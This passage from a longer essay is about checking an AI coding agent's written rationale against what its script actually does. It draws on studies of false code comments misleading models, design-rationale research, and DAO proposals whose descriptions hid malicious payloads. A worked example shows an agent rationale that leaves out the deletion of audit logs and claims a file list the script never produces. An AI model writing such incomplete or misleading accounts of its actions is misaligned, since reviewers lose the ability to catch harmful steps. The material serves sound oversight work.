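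The preference for checkable specifications assumes that reviewers can judge a specification. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each task showed a short function, an English description of what it should do, and a postcondition written by a language model. The postcondition was an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if its condition is false. The programmers could assume the function was correct and had to decide whether the postcondition was correct.

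The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Half the postconditions in the experiment were correct, so a programmer's approval raised the chance that a postcondition was correct from 50% to only about 59%.

One task concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect postcondition for it failed to remove repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it would reject the right answer, a single 1. Only 10% of those who saw this postcondition spotted that it was wrong. The correct postcondition, which 92% accepted, always lets an empty result pass, the same gap that Lahiri criticised in the specification for shared elements. It counts as correct in the experiment because it never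 rejects a right answer.

In most tasks the programmers also saw a comment that explained the postcondition in English. Some comments matched the postcondition exactly. Others added a condition, left one out, or did both. Kaufman and colleagues found no overall benefit from the comments, though they had expected one. With exact comments, programmers took about 20 seconds longer per task and were not significantly more accurate.

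Comments that left out a condition did some harm. The odds of a right judgement were only 0.58 times as high with such a comment as with an exact one. People were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5) and somewhat less accurate (54.3% against 62.7%), though Kaufman and colleagues call this difference in accuracy anecdotal. The evidence for the drop in accuracy is modest (p = 0.037), and the functions were all short.

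These comments restated the postcondition in English and gave no reasons. The programmers also had a description of the function's purpose, which the reviewer of the deletion command lacks. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about rationales. Two studies that Kaufman and colleagues cite are slightly more relevant. Börstler and Paech found that comments with information beyond the code, such as its purpose, made programs more readable but did not necessarily improve comprehension. In a study of the ComCat tool, comments that experts had helped to shape did improve understanding.

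The danger of an incomplete account does carry over. Suppose the agent writes that its command deletes every export that nobody has opened for 91 days. A reviewer might check the file type, the number of days and the directory, see that they all match, and think she has checked the script. But the sentence leaves out that `find` will also enter any other disk mounted under that directory. In a follow-up study, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud over five tasks each. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English first and then went to the code to confirm it. Someone who reads in that order is more likely to notice a false claim than an omission.

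The results count equally against replacing prose with specifications. If this experiment is any guide, a reviewer who reads only a postcondition will miss about half of the incorrect ones and feel just as confident.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, suggests where the misplaced confidence comes from. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand will usually get stuck if she doesn't understand it, but a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has passed the automatic tests and never find out that she misunderstood it. People also overestimate how well they could explain everyday devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers, and they tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Spinellis is applying general findings from psychology and has not measured code reviewers. Still, a clear paragraph of reasons may well strengthen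 the illusion of understanding, because understanding the paragraph can feel like understanding the script.

### When comments mislead models

The reviewer may also be another AI model. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily false English in a program misleads such models. The researchers used 1,279 problems built on short Python programs, and in the main test they asked 17 models what each program would output. They then added false comments, which don't affect how a program runs. When the models had to answer immediately, comments that misdescribed the code lowered their accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average, and a single plausible but false hint about the program's behaviour lowered it by 11.1 points.

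On the part of the test that used human-written programs, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 64.5% without false comments and 45.7% with them. When Lam and colleagues told it to ignore everything that wasn't code, its score rose only to 45.9%. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 94.4% without false comments and 87.5% with them. When Lam and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in these programs with meaningless ones, the models' average score fell by 8.2 points, so the models had evidently been using names as a kind of explanation.

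They also tested three models that reason at length before answering. On the human-written programs, o3-mini at its high-effort setting scored 100% without hints and about 72% with false ones. At low effort it lost less. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point. QwQ-32B also lost little, but on one problem it worked out the right output, rechecked it repeatedly because of the false hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

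All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Models have become much better at programming since then, and even in this test the larger and newer ones were mostly harder to mislead, so the percentages don't show how often a current model would fail. The o3-mini result is still a reason for caution, because that model could solve all the human-written problems but failed more than a quarter of them because of a false sentence.

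An operator can reduce the risk with little effort by stripping the comments from the script and having the model analyse it before seeing the rationale. A human reviewer could work the same way. Neither will learn the script's purpose from this, but they will have their own account of what the script does to compare with the agent's.

### When to ask for a rationale

In these experiments, prose seems to have helped when it gave readers information they didn't already have. The students in Rome did better with a written rationale, which contained reasons they couldn't have found in the decisions alone. Comments that repeated an assertion gave the programmers nothing new, and incomplete or false comments drew people and models away from the code. None of the experiments had reviewers approve or reject an agent's script, so any rule for code plans has to rest partly on argument.

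A rough calculation shows what the rule should depend on:

```
value of a rationale = (p0 − p1) × L − c
```

Here p0 is the chance that the reviewer makes the wrong decision without a rationale, p1 is the chance with one, L is the loss from a wrong decision, and c is the effort of reading and checking the text. Suppose that reconstructing the lost files after a wrongly approved deletion would take 200 hours, and that a rationale lowers the chance of this from 20% to 10%. The rationale saves 20 hours on average and takes perhaps ten minutes to check. If a wrong decision leads only to a ten-minute rerun, the same improvement saves one minute, and the text isn't worth reading. A rationale that falsely reassures the reviewer makes p1 larger than p0, so it has negative value however little effort it takes to write. Nobody has measured these chances for code plans, but a reviewer can usually tell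 whether they are large or small from four features of the plan.

Take the deletion command again, alongside a script that only reads:

```
find /srv/exports -type f -atime +90 -printf '%s\n' |
  awk '{ total += $1 } END { print total / 1e12, "TB" }'
```

This one selects the same files, adds up their sizes and prints the total, which on this server would be 1.7 TB. It doesn't open the files, because the file system stores their sizes separately.

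*Can anyone undo the effects?* This matters most because the answer largely determines L. The operator can ignore the total if it is useless, but files removed by `-delete` are lost unless a backup exists. A reviewer can sometimes ask for a safer script instead of an explanation, such as one that moves the old files to a holding directory for a month. That doesn't work very well here. If the directory is on the same volume, the move frees no space, which defeats purpose A. Wherever the directory is, the company still holds the personal data, which defeats purpose B. This job eventually requires permanent deletion, and somebody has to be sure of the reason first.

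Several purposes nearly always fit the code, so the reviewer should ask whether they would lead her to different decisions. Purposes A and B would, because of the archive copies. The reading script could also serve either purpose, by forecasting how much space a clean-up would free or by giving a first look at how much old data the company holds. She would approve it in both cases, so she doesn't need to know which. She also doesn't need to ask if she gave the agent the job herself, provided that the agent understood her.

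*Does success depend on facts outside the code?* The deletion relies on accurate access times and, under purpose A, on an archive. The reading script also relies on access times, and under `noatime` its total would be too high. A wrong total does no harm until somebody acts on it, but if the agent cites the 1.7 TB as a reason for the deletion, the deletion's rationale should state the assumption that access times are accurate.

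*Will somebody have to change or stop the plan later?* The design-rationale experiments support this criterion most directly, because they tested people who had to revisit or reuse other people's decisions. Suppose the deletion command runs every night. Under purpose A, an administrator should switch it off once the company installs bigger disks, because it would then be deleting files for no benefit. Under purpose B, she must leave it running as long as the promise to customers stands, however much space there is. She can't tell from the command which to do. Nobody has to make this decision about the reading script if it runs once and prints a number.

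If nobody can undo the effects, a "yes" to any of the other three questions is reason enough to hold the script until the agent supplies a rationale. If the effects are easy to undo, a rationale is mainly worth requiring for plans that will run again. By this standard, the deletion command needs a rationale and the reading script doesn't.

A reviewer still has to be careful about what counts as only reading. Suppose the agent proposes to find personal data by searching every file under `/srv/exports` for customers' names. On an ordinary Linux server, reading the old files would update their access times. For the next 90 days, the deletion command would find almost nothing to delete, and no one could tell from those timestamps which files people had been using. If the script also sent the names it found to an outside service, that disclosure couldn't be undone. The agent should explain a script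 like that before anyone approves it, even though it doesn't change the contents of any file.

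## What to put in the rationale

If a reviewer holds the deletion command until the agent explains it, she has to know what to ask for. If the agent says only that the disk is full, she has a reason, but she still doesn't know whether the files have copies, how much space the command will free, or whether the agent considered anything less drastic. A useful rationale has five parts: the purpose, the assumptions, the expected consequences with numbers, the rejected alternatives, and the conditions under which to stop. Studies of what developers look for support most of this list, though the case for stopping conditions rests more on argument.

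### What developers mean by "why"

In *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan and Servant suspected that "why is the code this way?" is really several questions. They interviewed 20 developers and surveyed another 24 about commits, the individual changes that a version-control system records. Each interviewee first divided the reasons for a commit into parts unaided, then saw a list of nine parts from earlier research and could add or remove items. The researchers merged the answers into fifteen components under four themes.

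| Theme | Components | What the deletion command shows |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | goal, need, benefits | nothing certain |
| Design | constraints, alternatives, selected alternative, dependencies | the option the agent chose, but not why |
| Execution | committer, time, location, modifications, explanation of modifications | where the command acts and what it does |
| Evaluation | validation, maturity stage, side effects | nothing directly |

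In the researchers' example, a developer adds a way to sort a shop's products by price. The *goal* is the sorting function, and the *need* is a customer's request for it. One *constraint* is that the devices that will run the program have little memory. One *alternative*, bucket sort, would have required knowing the highest price in advance. The entry for the *selected alternative* explains that the developer chose heap sort because it uses little memory and its speed is predictable. *Validation* explains how the change achieves the goal.

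Developers needed most of the components about equally often. *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, a longer account of the same research by Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, lists the most needed as modifications, goal, location, need, committer and time. The hardest to find were alternatives, side effects, constraints, dependencies, the reason for the selected alternative, benefits and validation. A reviewer can read the modifications and the location from the script, but she needs the agent to supply the goal, the need and most of the hard-to-find components.

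About 70% of the developers said they recorded their reasons often or almost always. But when Al Safwan and Servant asked about individual components of the rationale, the figures were much lower for everything that version control doesn't save automatically. Developers rarely wrote down alternatives, the reason for their choice, constraints or how mature the code was. A developer who has recorded only the goal may believe she has explained the change.

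The samples were small, the researchers recruited largely through personal contacts, and the list of nine parts may have steered the answers. The interviewees also disagreed about what belongs in a rationale. Three of the 20 removed "alternatives" from the list, and one objected that "alternatives is not something that you actually implement!"

Fifteen headings would be too many for most scripts in any case. Many projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, give contributors a template to fill in when they propose a change. People leave some headings empty, often because they don't suit the change. In *Toward Better Understanding and Documentation of Rationale for Code Changes*, Al Safwan (2023) trained models to predict which headings will be left empty, so that contributors can skip them. An agent would probably fill in every heading, and the reviewer would have to read fifteen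 answers to find the few that matter.

### Reasons in the Linux kernel

Developers write reasons down when a project expects them to. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the operating system, encourages contributors to explain the motivation for each change in its commit message. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) studied the messages for one component, the Out-of-Memory Killer, which forces a program to quit when the computer runs out of memory. They sorted 2,234 sentences from 366 messages into decisions (what the change does), supporting facts (how things stand now) and rationale (the reason for a decision, or a value judgement). A sentence could belong to more than one category.

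One of these messages describes a change that gives the Killer its own limit on how often it may write to the system log. After stating the change, the message explains that all log messages currently share one limit, and that another part of the system may be flooding the log, which shouldn't restrict the Killer's own messages. A reader who has never seen the code can follow this reasoning and disagree with it.

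Of the 366 messages, 98.9% contained at least one sentence of rationale, and in an average message about 61% of the sentences contained some. Both figures are generous, partly because the researchers picked this component expecting to find good explanations there. When the three people labelling a sentence couldn't agree, it received every label any of them gave it. Words such as "fix" and "cleanup" also counted as reasons because they imply a judgement, so the sentence "Unify it." counts as both a decision and a rationale. Only 49 sentences contained rationale alone.

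*CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) presents a tool that uses the method to label sentences automatically. In four more parts of the kernel, 84.9% to 94.3% of the messages contained rationale. The tool can also score a new message and displays a warning if fewer than half the sentences contain rationale. Five graduate students tried this feature and found it easy to use, though the researchers are still working out where to set the threshold.

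An operator could run such a tool on an agent's rationales, but a reviewer needs to know which questions the agent has answered, and a count of sentences can't show that. An agent that wrote "This is a useful cleanup" five times would probably pass. "Disk use will fall to 74%" might count against the agent, because these definitions treat a sentence about the state of the system after the change as a decision.

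### The five parts and their uses

Someone should be able to check the purpose without reading the script, as with "disk use on this volume is below 80%". "Delete the files that nobody has opened for 91 days" is inadequate because it only repeats the command. The test is whether the purpose could still fail if the script ran perfectly. A perfect run would always delete the old files, but disk use could still be above 80% afterwards.

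Once the reviewer knows the purpose, she can compare it with what the user asked for. The agent should also state the need behind the purpose and say where it learned both. For example, it might write that the operator made the request on Monday because the nightly exports were running out of room. The reviewer can then look up Monday's message. She may also know that a new disk arrives tomorrow, which would make deleting anything unnecessary.

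Every plan rests on many assumptions, such as that the power will stay on. An assumption belongs in the rationale if the reviewer can't tell from the script whether it is true and would decide differently if it were false. The assumptions about the archive copies and the access times both meet this test. It also helps if the agent states whether it checked a fact, was told it by someone or took it for granted, so that the reviewer knows where to spend her time.

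Unwritten assumptions can be hard to correct later. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist describe an example in *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*: TCAS, the system that advises airline pilots how to avoid a collision. About four years after its designers completed the original specification, experts discovered that the design didn't adequately cover the case where one pilot ignores the advice. The other aircraft's system must then reverse the advice to its own pilot. Adding this reversal required extensive changes, some of which introduced subtle errors that took years to find and correct. If the designers had written down the assumption that both pilots follow their instructions, an earlier reviewer could have objected to it.

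If the rationale lists the expected consequences, the reviewer can test the agent's understanding twice. Before the run, she can compare the predicted 12,400 files with the output of a trial run. Afterwards, she can compare the predicted 74% with the actual disk use. A reading of 85% would mean that the deletion had freed only 0.6 TB instead of 1.7 TB, and that the agent had misunderstood something about the files or the disk. If the agent had predicted only that "disk use will fall substantially", it could still claim success at 85%. The list should include unwelcome results too, since side effects are among the components that developers find hardest to recover. Here, for example, anybody who wants one of these exports next month will have to fetch it from the archive.

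If the rationale lists the options the agent rejected and why, the reviewer can see whether her preferred solution is among them and whether the objection to it is sound. The developers in Al Safwan and Servant's study needed to know about alternatives only a few times a year on average, but had great trouble finding them when they did. An agent can easily invent an alternative just to reject it, so its reasons should be checkable. "Moving the files would be less efficient" is nearly useless, whereas a reviewer can quickly confirm that "the cheaper storage server has only 0.9 TB free." That reason no longer applies if the server is enlarged.

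Stopping conditions are not among the fifteen components, perhaps because developers can usually reverse a commit. A deletion often can't be reversed, and the facts may change between the reviewer's approval and the run. Written conditions let her approve the plan subject to limits, such as a maximum number of files in the trial run. Most of these limits have to apply before the start, since interrupting `find` halfway doesn't restore the files it has already deleted. After the run, an agent that has missed its target may try again with a 30-day cutoff instead of a 90-day one, and the rationale should require a new approval for that. A script that runs every night also needs a condition for retiring it.

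### What one step does for another

A plan with several steps raises a further question: why is each step there? Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, have recorded answers to it since the 1970s. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, review this work. Its basic unit is the causal link, which has three members:

```
⟨ s, P, w ⟩     step s makes condition P true, and step w needs P
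```

In one of their examples, the scaffolding must be up at step 6 of a building plan, and step 4 puts it up.

Suppose the agent can't rely on existing archive copies and proposes three steps instead of a single command:

1. Write a list of the files that nobody has opened for 91 days.
2. Copy every file on the list to the archive.
3. Delete every file on the list.

The links between the steps are these:

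```
step 1  --[ the list exists ]-------------------->  step 2
step 1  --[ the list exists ]-------------------->  step 3
step 2  --[ every listed file has a copy ]------->  step 3
```

The agent copies the files so that it can delete the originals safely. The last link shows that the condition must hold until step 3 has finished, so a job that emptied the archive between steps 2 and 3 would ruin the plan. If the archive already had a copy of every file, the agent could skip step 2 without harming the rest of the plan. A reviewer who saw only the three commands would have to work this out.

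The links don't explain why anybody wants the files deleted. The agent could add a fourth link from step 3 to a goal, such as disk use below 80%, but it would have to get the goal from somewhere else. Polyak and Tate describe the traditional planning problem as having three inputs: the goal, the starting state and a description of the domain.

The same three steps, linked in the same way, can also serve different goals. The company may want to free up disk space, or it may want to move old customer records off a server that two hundred employees can log in to and into an archive that only three can open.

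Some planning systems also distinguish conditions that a plan must bring about from conditions that it may take for granted. In Polyak and Tate's example, a carpet layer's plan includes sweeping the floor but not building it. The three-step plan has a step to produce the archive copies. The one-line deletion command depends on the copies but doesn't produce them, so they belong among its assumptions.

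Another kind of record connects steps to the decisions behind them. In 1975 Hayes described one for a robot that pushes boxes from room to room. If the robot finds a door locked, the planner can trace the blocked move to the decision that introduced it, discard only what depended on that decision, and find another route. With a similar record for the deletion plan, an agent that found the access times unreliable would have to replace `-atime` and recalculate the 74%, but not reconsider whether deleted files need copies.

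When Polyak and Tate were writing, planning research had given the least attention to why a planner preferred one option to another. People seem to want to know these reasons. The review cites a study by Gross and colleagues in which two people made a plan together by microphone. They always went beyond listing actions, stating goals and relevant facts and pointing out problems with each other's proposals.

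### Forms for recording reasons

Engineers already have several written forms for this kind of information. An architecture decision record is a short note about one important design choice, usually kept with the code. It typically has headings for the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, and some versions add the options considered. If the team changes its decision, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded. This works well for a lasting choice, such as which storage system to use, but the format has no regular place for a prediction that somebody will test the next day.

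In *Intent Specifications*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2000) proposed a more thorough form, which arranges the documents for a whole system by purpose. Ordinary specifications instead divide a system into parts and then into smaller parts. Navarro and colleagues explain that each level of such a hierarchy describes *what* the system does and the next level down describes *how*, but nobody can infer *why* from either.

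From top to bottom, the seven levels of an intent specification are project management, the system's purpose, design principles, architecture, detailed design, code and operation. From purpose down to code, each level gives the goals for the one below, and links connect every goal to the means of achieving it. A reader follows a link up to see why something is there and down to see how the engineers achieved it.

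Owens, Herring and colleagues (2008), in *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission*, illustrate the links with a spacecraft that lands on a planet:

```
Accident          The spacecraft is damaged or destroyed.
   ↑ why   ↓ how
Hazard            It touches the surface at more than 10 m/s.
   (which gives the safety constraint: it must not do so)
   ↑ why   ↓ how
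Design decisions  A sensor measures vertical speeds from -15 to 15 m/s.
                  Above 10 m/s, the craft enters a contingency mode.
```

An engineer who wants to save money on the sensor can follow the links upward and see that a sensor that reads only up to 8 m/s wouldn't do. The links also show which parts of the design rely on an assumption. Owens and colleagues point out that safety documents often list assumptions without such links, so when an assumption changes, finding out what it affects takes a great deal of work.

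The deletion command is short enough that a few lines can link each part to its purpose and to what it relies on. `-delete` is meant to free space and relies on the archive copies. `-atime +90` is meant to spare files that people still use and relies on the access times. But the 90 also affects how much space the command frees, so a reviewer who changes it to 30 to free more space puts more of people's working files at risk.

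*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a book chapter on the method, argues that an intent specification needs no information beyond what a detailed specification commonly contains, and that it can be written in a text editor with hyperlinks. Collecting that information may still be the hard part. Hillman (2024) told systems engineers in a talk that previous attempts to capture design intent had not succeeded.

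OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives a template for the ExecPlan, a document that the coding agent Codex writes before a long job and updates as it works. Codex must begin by explaining why the work matters to a user. It must treat its reader as a complete beginner, repeat any assumption it relies on, and give the exact commands with their expected output. It must also provide a way to retry or undo risky steps, and spell out backups or safe fallbacks for destructive ones. A log records each decision with its reason, date and author.

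| Form | Purpose | Assumptions | Expected results | Rejected alternatives | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture decision record | in the context | in the context, if anywhere | consequences, usually without numbers | in some versions | when a new record replaces it |
| Intent specification | on its own level, with links down to the code | on each level, with links to what relies on them | test plans and results | within the reasons for design decisions | a failed assumption calls for a new safety analysis |
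| ExecPlan | in the opening lines | wherever the outcome depends on them | commands with sample output | no separate field | ways to retry or undo, but no general stopping rule |

The ExecPlan comes closest to what a reviewer of a code plan needs, and OpenAI says users can check the agent's approach in it before work starts. However, its instruction to resolve ambiguities without the user and explain the choice suits an approval step badly. If the user's request could mean either purpose A or purpose B, the agent would pick one and write a confident plan for it. If the plan involves a permanent deletion, the agent should ask the user instead.

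### Before the code or after it

An agent can write the rationale before or after the script. Al Safwan and Servant's themes suggest that neither order suits every part of the rationale, since developers assess constraints and alternatives before writing the code, and validation and side effects afterwards. None of these studies compared the two orders, so the advice here is based on how each is likely to go wrong.

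If the agent writes the rationale first, the script may end up not matching it. The agent might write that it will delete exports *created* more than 90 days ago, then find that creation times aren't available, switch to `-atime`, which tests when a file was last accessed, and leave the rationale uncorrected. OpenAI tries to prevent this by requiring the agent to revise every affected section when a plan changes and to add a note on what changed and why.

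Writing the script first carries a less visible risk, because a language model can easily produce a purpose that fits a finished command. A purpose produced this way can't expose a mistake in the command, and neither can one the reviewer guesses from the code. The alternatives the agent says it rejected may also be ones it first thought of while writing the explanation.

Writing the parts at different times is probably safest. The agent should state the purpose before it writes any code, preferably in the user's own words, along with any limits the user has set. It can note assumptions and rejected alternatives as they come up. It can add the numbers only once the script exists, but must do so before the real run, because afterwards they would no longer be predictions. A count of 12,400 files from a trial run is already a measurement, but the 74% is still a prediction because a trial run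 frees no space.

Once the script is finished, the agent should reread the whole text. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* similarly allows engineers to work on the levels of an intent specification in any order, as long as all are complete at the end.

### A specimen

For the deletion command under purpose A, an agent might submit this rationale:

> The exports volume is 91% full, and on Monday the operator asked for disk use below 80% because the nightly exports are running out of room. This script deletes customer exports that nobody has opened for more than 90 days, which it identifies from the server's record of access times. Every deleted file has an archive copy, and the script lists the files it deletes so that anyone who misses one can ask for the copy. It will delete 12,400 files totaling 1.7 TB, bringing disk use down to 74%. Moving the files to the cheaper storage server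 would be gentler, but that server has only 0.9 TB free, and a new disk would take three weeks to arrive. The script should not be run if disk use is already below 80% or if a trial run finds more than 13,000 files. If disk use is still 80% or higher afterwards, nothing newer should be deleted without asking first.

This rationale has all five parts, and a reviewer can read it in about a minute. She can check some of its sentences against the script, but she will need the server, the archive or the operator to check the others.

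## Checking that the rationale describes what the script does

The example rationale for the deletion command has all five parts and reads well, but it contains two errors. The command deletes some files the agent didn't mention, and it doesn't do one thing the agent said it would. To find such errors, a reviewer has to compare the rationale with the script in both directions. She lists the script's effects and looks for the words in the rationale that support each one, then lists the rationale's claims about the script and looks for the operation that fulfils each one.

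### From the script to the words

She should start with the script, because people who read the explanation first tend to check only what it mentions. She also needs a trial run. This one counts the matching files in each directory directly under `/srv/exports`:

```
find /srv/exports -type f -atime +90 -printf '%P\n' |
  cut -d/ -f1 | sort | uniq -c

    800 audit
   7300 billing
   4300 sales
```

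The counts add up to 12,400, as the agent predicted. But the `audit` directory holds logs of which employees opened which customers' records. These logs are not customer exports, and nothing in the rationale supports deleting them, so their deletion is an undeclared action. A reviewer who compared only the totals would have missed it. The agent had probably counted the files with a similar trial run, which is why its total was correct even though it described the files wrongly.

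Nobody can consider 12,400 files one at a time, but a single entry such as "deletes old files" would hide the logs again. A sensible rule is to keep splitting the effects into groups until the reviewer would give the same answer about everything in each group. Splitting by directory was enough here, but on another server she might have to split by owner or file type.

The list also has to cover what happens inside any tool that the script calls. GNU documents `find` thoroughly, but many agents' scripts call tools from MCP servers, whose code the reviewer may never see. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found 9.93% of the pairs inconsistent. A language model judged the pairs, so the figure is approximate. In their example, a tool described as a weather query also stores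 the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends a report to an analytics service. Someone reviewing a script that calls this tool sees only a request for the weather.

Shi and colleagues call a tool inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

```
F_claimed ≠ F_actual      or      E_actual ⊈ E_claimed
```

F is what the tool is for, and E is its set of side effects, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. F has to match its description exactly, but the side effects only have to be among those the developer disclosed. A tool can therefore meet the definition even if a promised side effect never happens. That is too lenient for a code plan, because people may rely on a promised side effect such as a log.

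### From the words to the script

The agent promised a log of just this sort. Here are the rationale's claims about the script, with the operation that should fulfil each:

| Claim | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes customer exports | `find /srv/exports -type f ... -delete` | fulfilled, but the same operation deletes audit logs |
| Nobody has opened them for more than 90 days, according to the access times | `-atime +90` | fulfilled, to within a day |
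| It deletes 12,400 files totaling 1.7 TB | the whole command | the trial run gives the same count |
| It lists the files it deletes | none | unfulfilled |

With `-delete` alone, `find` removes files without printing their names. To produce the list it offered as a safeguard, the agent would have had to add `-print` and save the output. Without that list, people may not find out that the script deleted their files.

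There is a smaller discrepancy in the 90-day limit, because the command keeps a file last opened 90 and a half days ago. Most reviewers would accept this if the purpose is to free disk space, but they might not if the 90 days came from a promise to customers.

The rest of the rationale consists of factual claims and stopping conditions. The reviewer has to check elsewhere that the disk is 91% full, that every file has an archive copy, and that the cheaper server has only 0.9 TB free, because these claims aren't about what the script does. She shouldn't accept them merely because nothing in the script contradicts them. The stopping conditions are instructions to whoever runs the script. But if the agent had written "the script stops if disk use is already below 80%", that would be another claim the script doesn't fulfil, since the command never measures disk use.

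### Voting on a description

The closest real counterpart to this kind of review is on-chain governance. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, and its members vote on changes. Each proposal has a description in ordinary language and a payload, a set of encoded calls to those programs. If the vote passes, the blockchain executes the payload, and usually nobody can reverse it. Few members can decode a payload, so most vote on the description.

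Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, define a mismatch between the two. Write *d* for the description and *p* for the payload. Running the payload produces a trace, ψ(p), which records the calls it makes and the changes that result. A voter who reads the description will expect a certain behaviour, φ(d). Cons is a test of whether the expected behaviour is consistent with the trace, and a proposal is mismatched when the test fails:

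```
Cons(φ(d), ψ(p)) = False
```

Nobody can compute φ(d) directly, so the experts who labelled proposals for the study called a proposal mismatched if its trace contained at least one action that the description neither mentioned nor implied. This rule catches undeclared actions but misses claims that the script doesn't fulfil. For the deletion command, it would catch the audit logs but miss the absent list.

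One case comes from a DAO called Pepe Cash. A member proposed to move two thirds of the tokens in one wallet, about 4.03 trillion, to a named marketing wallet. In the description, the member cited earlier discussions among members and closely copied the description of a legitimate proposal they had already approved. The members approved this proposal too, but its payload sent 12.62 trillion tokens to a different address, which the proposer controlled.

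The description and payload of that proposal both concerned a transfer of the same token but differed in the recipient and the amount, so a check that compared only the type of action would have passed it. In an attempted takeover of Fei DAO, the type of action differed too. The proposer described a routine exchange of tokens for 94,000 DAI, a digital currency, but the payload would have handed administrative control to an attacker. At Aggregated Finance, a proposal whose whole description was the letter "a" also passed the vote, and its payload transferred 90 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

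Cai and colleagues count at least 33 documented attacks on DAO governance since 2016. They judge that a mismatch was central to 26 of them, with losses of about $201 million.

### Getting the trace

Before anyone can compare a description with a trace, somebody has to obtain the trace. Reading the payload may not be enough, because its effect can depend on the state of the blockchain when it runs. It might, for example, calculate the size of a transfer from the current price of a token. Some voting sites show a predicted result, but the proposer supplies it. Cai and colleagues therefore run the payload themselves on a copy of the blockchain:

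1. From the DAO's past transactions, they work out which functions it uses to propose, vote and execute, how long each stage lasts, and which accounts vote.
2. They copy the state of Ethereum as it stood one block after the member submitted the proposal.
3. On the copy, they cast enough votes in the names of past voters, move the clock forward and execute the payload.
4. They record the calls and discard any that change nothing or repeat another call.

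This needs only public data, so a warning can reach the members while they can still vote against the proposal. The simulation worked for 332 of 358 active DAOs and for 9,098 of their 10,190 executed proposals.

A reviewer of the deletion command could do something similar by running it on a snapshot of the volume. That would show her more than the trial run with `-printf`. She would see that the audit logs had disappeared from the copy and that no list of deleted files had appeared.

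A simulation doesn't cover later changes to the code. In an attack on Tornado Cash, members approved a harmless proposal, and the attacker changed its code before execution. A code plan has the same weakness if the agent can edit the script after approval, so the executor should compare the script with the approved version before running it.

### One quotation for each action

Cai and colleagues tested whether a language model could tell if a proposal's description matched its trace, using 144 labelled proposals. Asked for one overall verdict, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 46.6% of the real mismatches (its recall), and 61.2% of its flags were right (its precision). The published percentages imply that about 88 of the 144 proposals, or 61%, were mismatched, so flagging proposals at random would have been right about as often.

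Their alternative is evidence mapping, in which the model receives the description and a list of the actions in the trace. For each action, the model has to quote the sentence or phrase that explicitly justifies it, or report that there isn't one. With the specimen rationale, the model would quote "deletes customer exports that nobody has opened" for the deletion of 11,600 billing and sales files, but would find nothing to quote for the deletion of 800 audit logs. A model that gives a general verdict can easily overlook the logs, because nearly everything else in the rationale fits.

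Evidence mapping raised recall with all eight models in the study. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Recall, overall verdict | Precision, overall verdict | Recall, evidence mapping | Precision, evidence mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 64.8% | 70.4% | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 72.9% | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.1% | 79.0% | 85.7% | 81.4% |
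| Kimi K3 | 54.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 62.0% |

Newer models did not reliably find the mismatches when asked for an overall verdict. Claude Fable 5 missed almost two thirds of them, more than the much older GPT-4o did. Evidence mapping did lower precision with three of the eight models, including Kimi K3, so a reviewer would have had more false alarms to deal with.

The wording of the question also affects a model's answer. Shi and colleagues point out that a model asked to confirm consistency may miss subtle faults, while a model asked to look for faults may see bad intentions in innocent code. Their checker uses both questions and adds a step to resolve any conflict between the answers.

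The full method of Cai and colleagues adds a stricter standard for dangerous actions, such as transferring funds or changing who has control. For these, the quotation has to name an address, an amount or a specific operation, and a general verb such as "update" isn't enough. On the same 144 proposals, this raised GPT-4o's recall to 100%, with 79.3% precision. On a larger set of 3,864 labelled proposals, recall was 98.3% and precision 81.7%. The 46.6% comes from the smaller set, so it should be compared with the 100%. One pass with GPT-4o took about nine seconds and cost less than two cents.

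An organisation that adopts this check for code plans should expect lower precision. In the larger set, 893 proposals, nearly a quarter, were mismatched. The reported rates imply that the method also flagged about 200 of the 2,971 sound ones, or 6.6%. If only two plans in a hundred had an undeclared action, the same rates would give six or seven false alarms for every two real ones. That may be acceptable for permanent deletions, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to clear up, but it would be tiresome for scripts that only read files.

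Whoever writes the description can also try to mislead the checker. Cai and colleagues tested their method against deliberately deceptive wording, and it withstood most but not all attempts. A reviewer who has reason to distrust an agent therefore can't treat a pass as proof that the rationale is accurate.

### Malice, carelessness and strictness

The researchers also ran the method on the 10,190 executed proposals. It flagged 671, of which they confirmed by hand that 544 were mismatched. They classified 69 of these as malicious, which required both a dangerous undisclosed action and a description that actively hid or contradicted it. The other 475 were careless. Some administrators, for instance, treated proposals as a private change log and wrote only a word or two.

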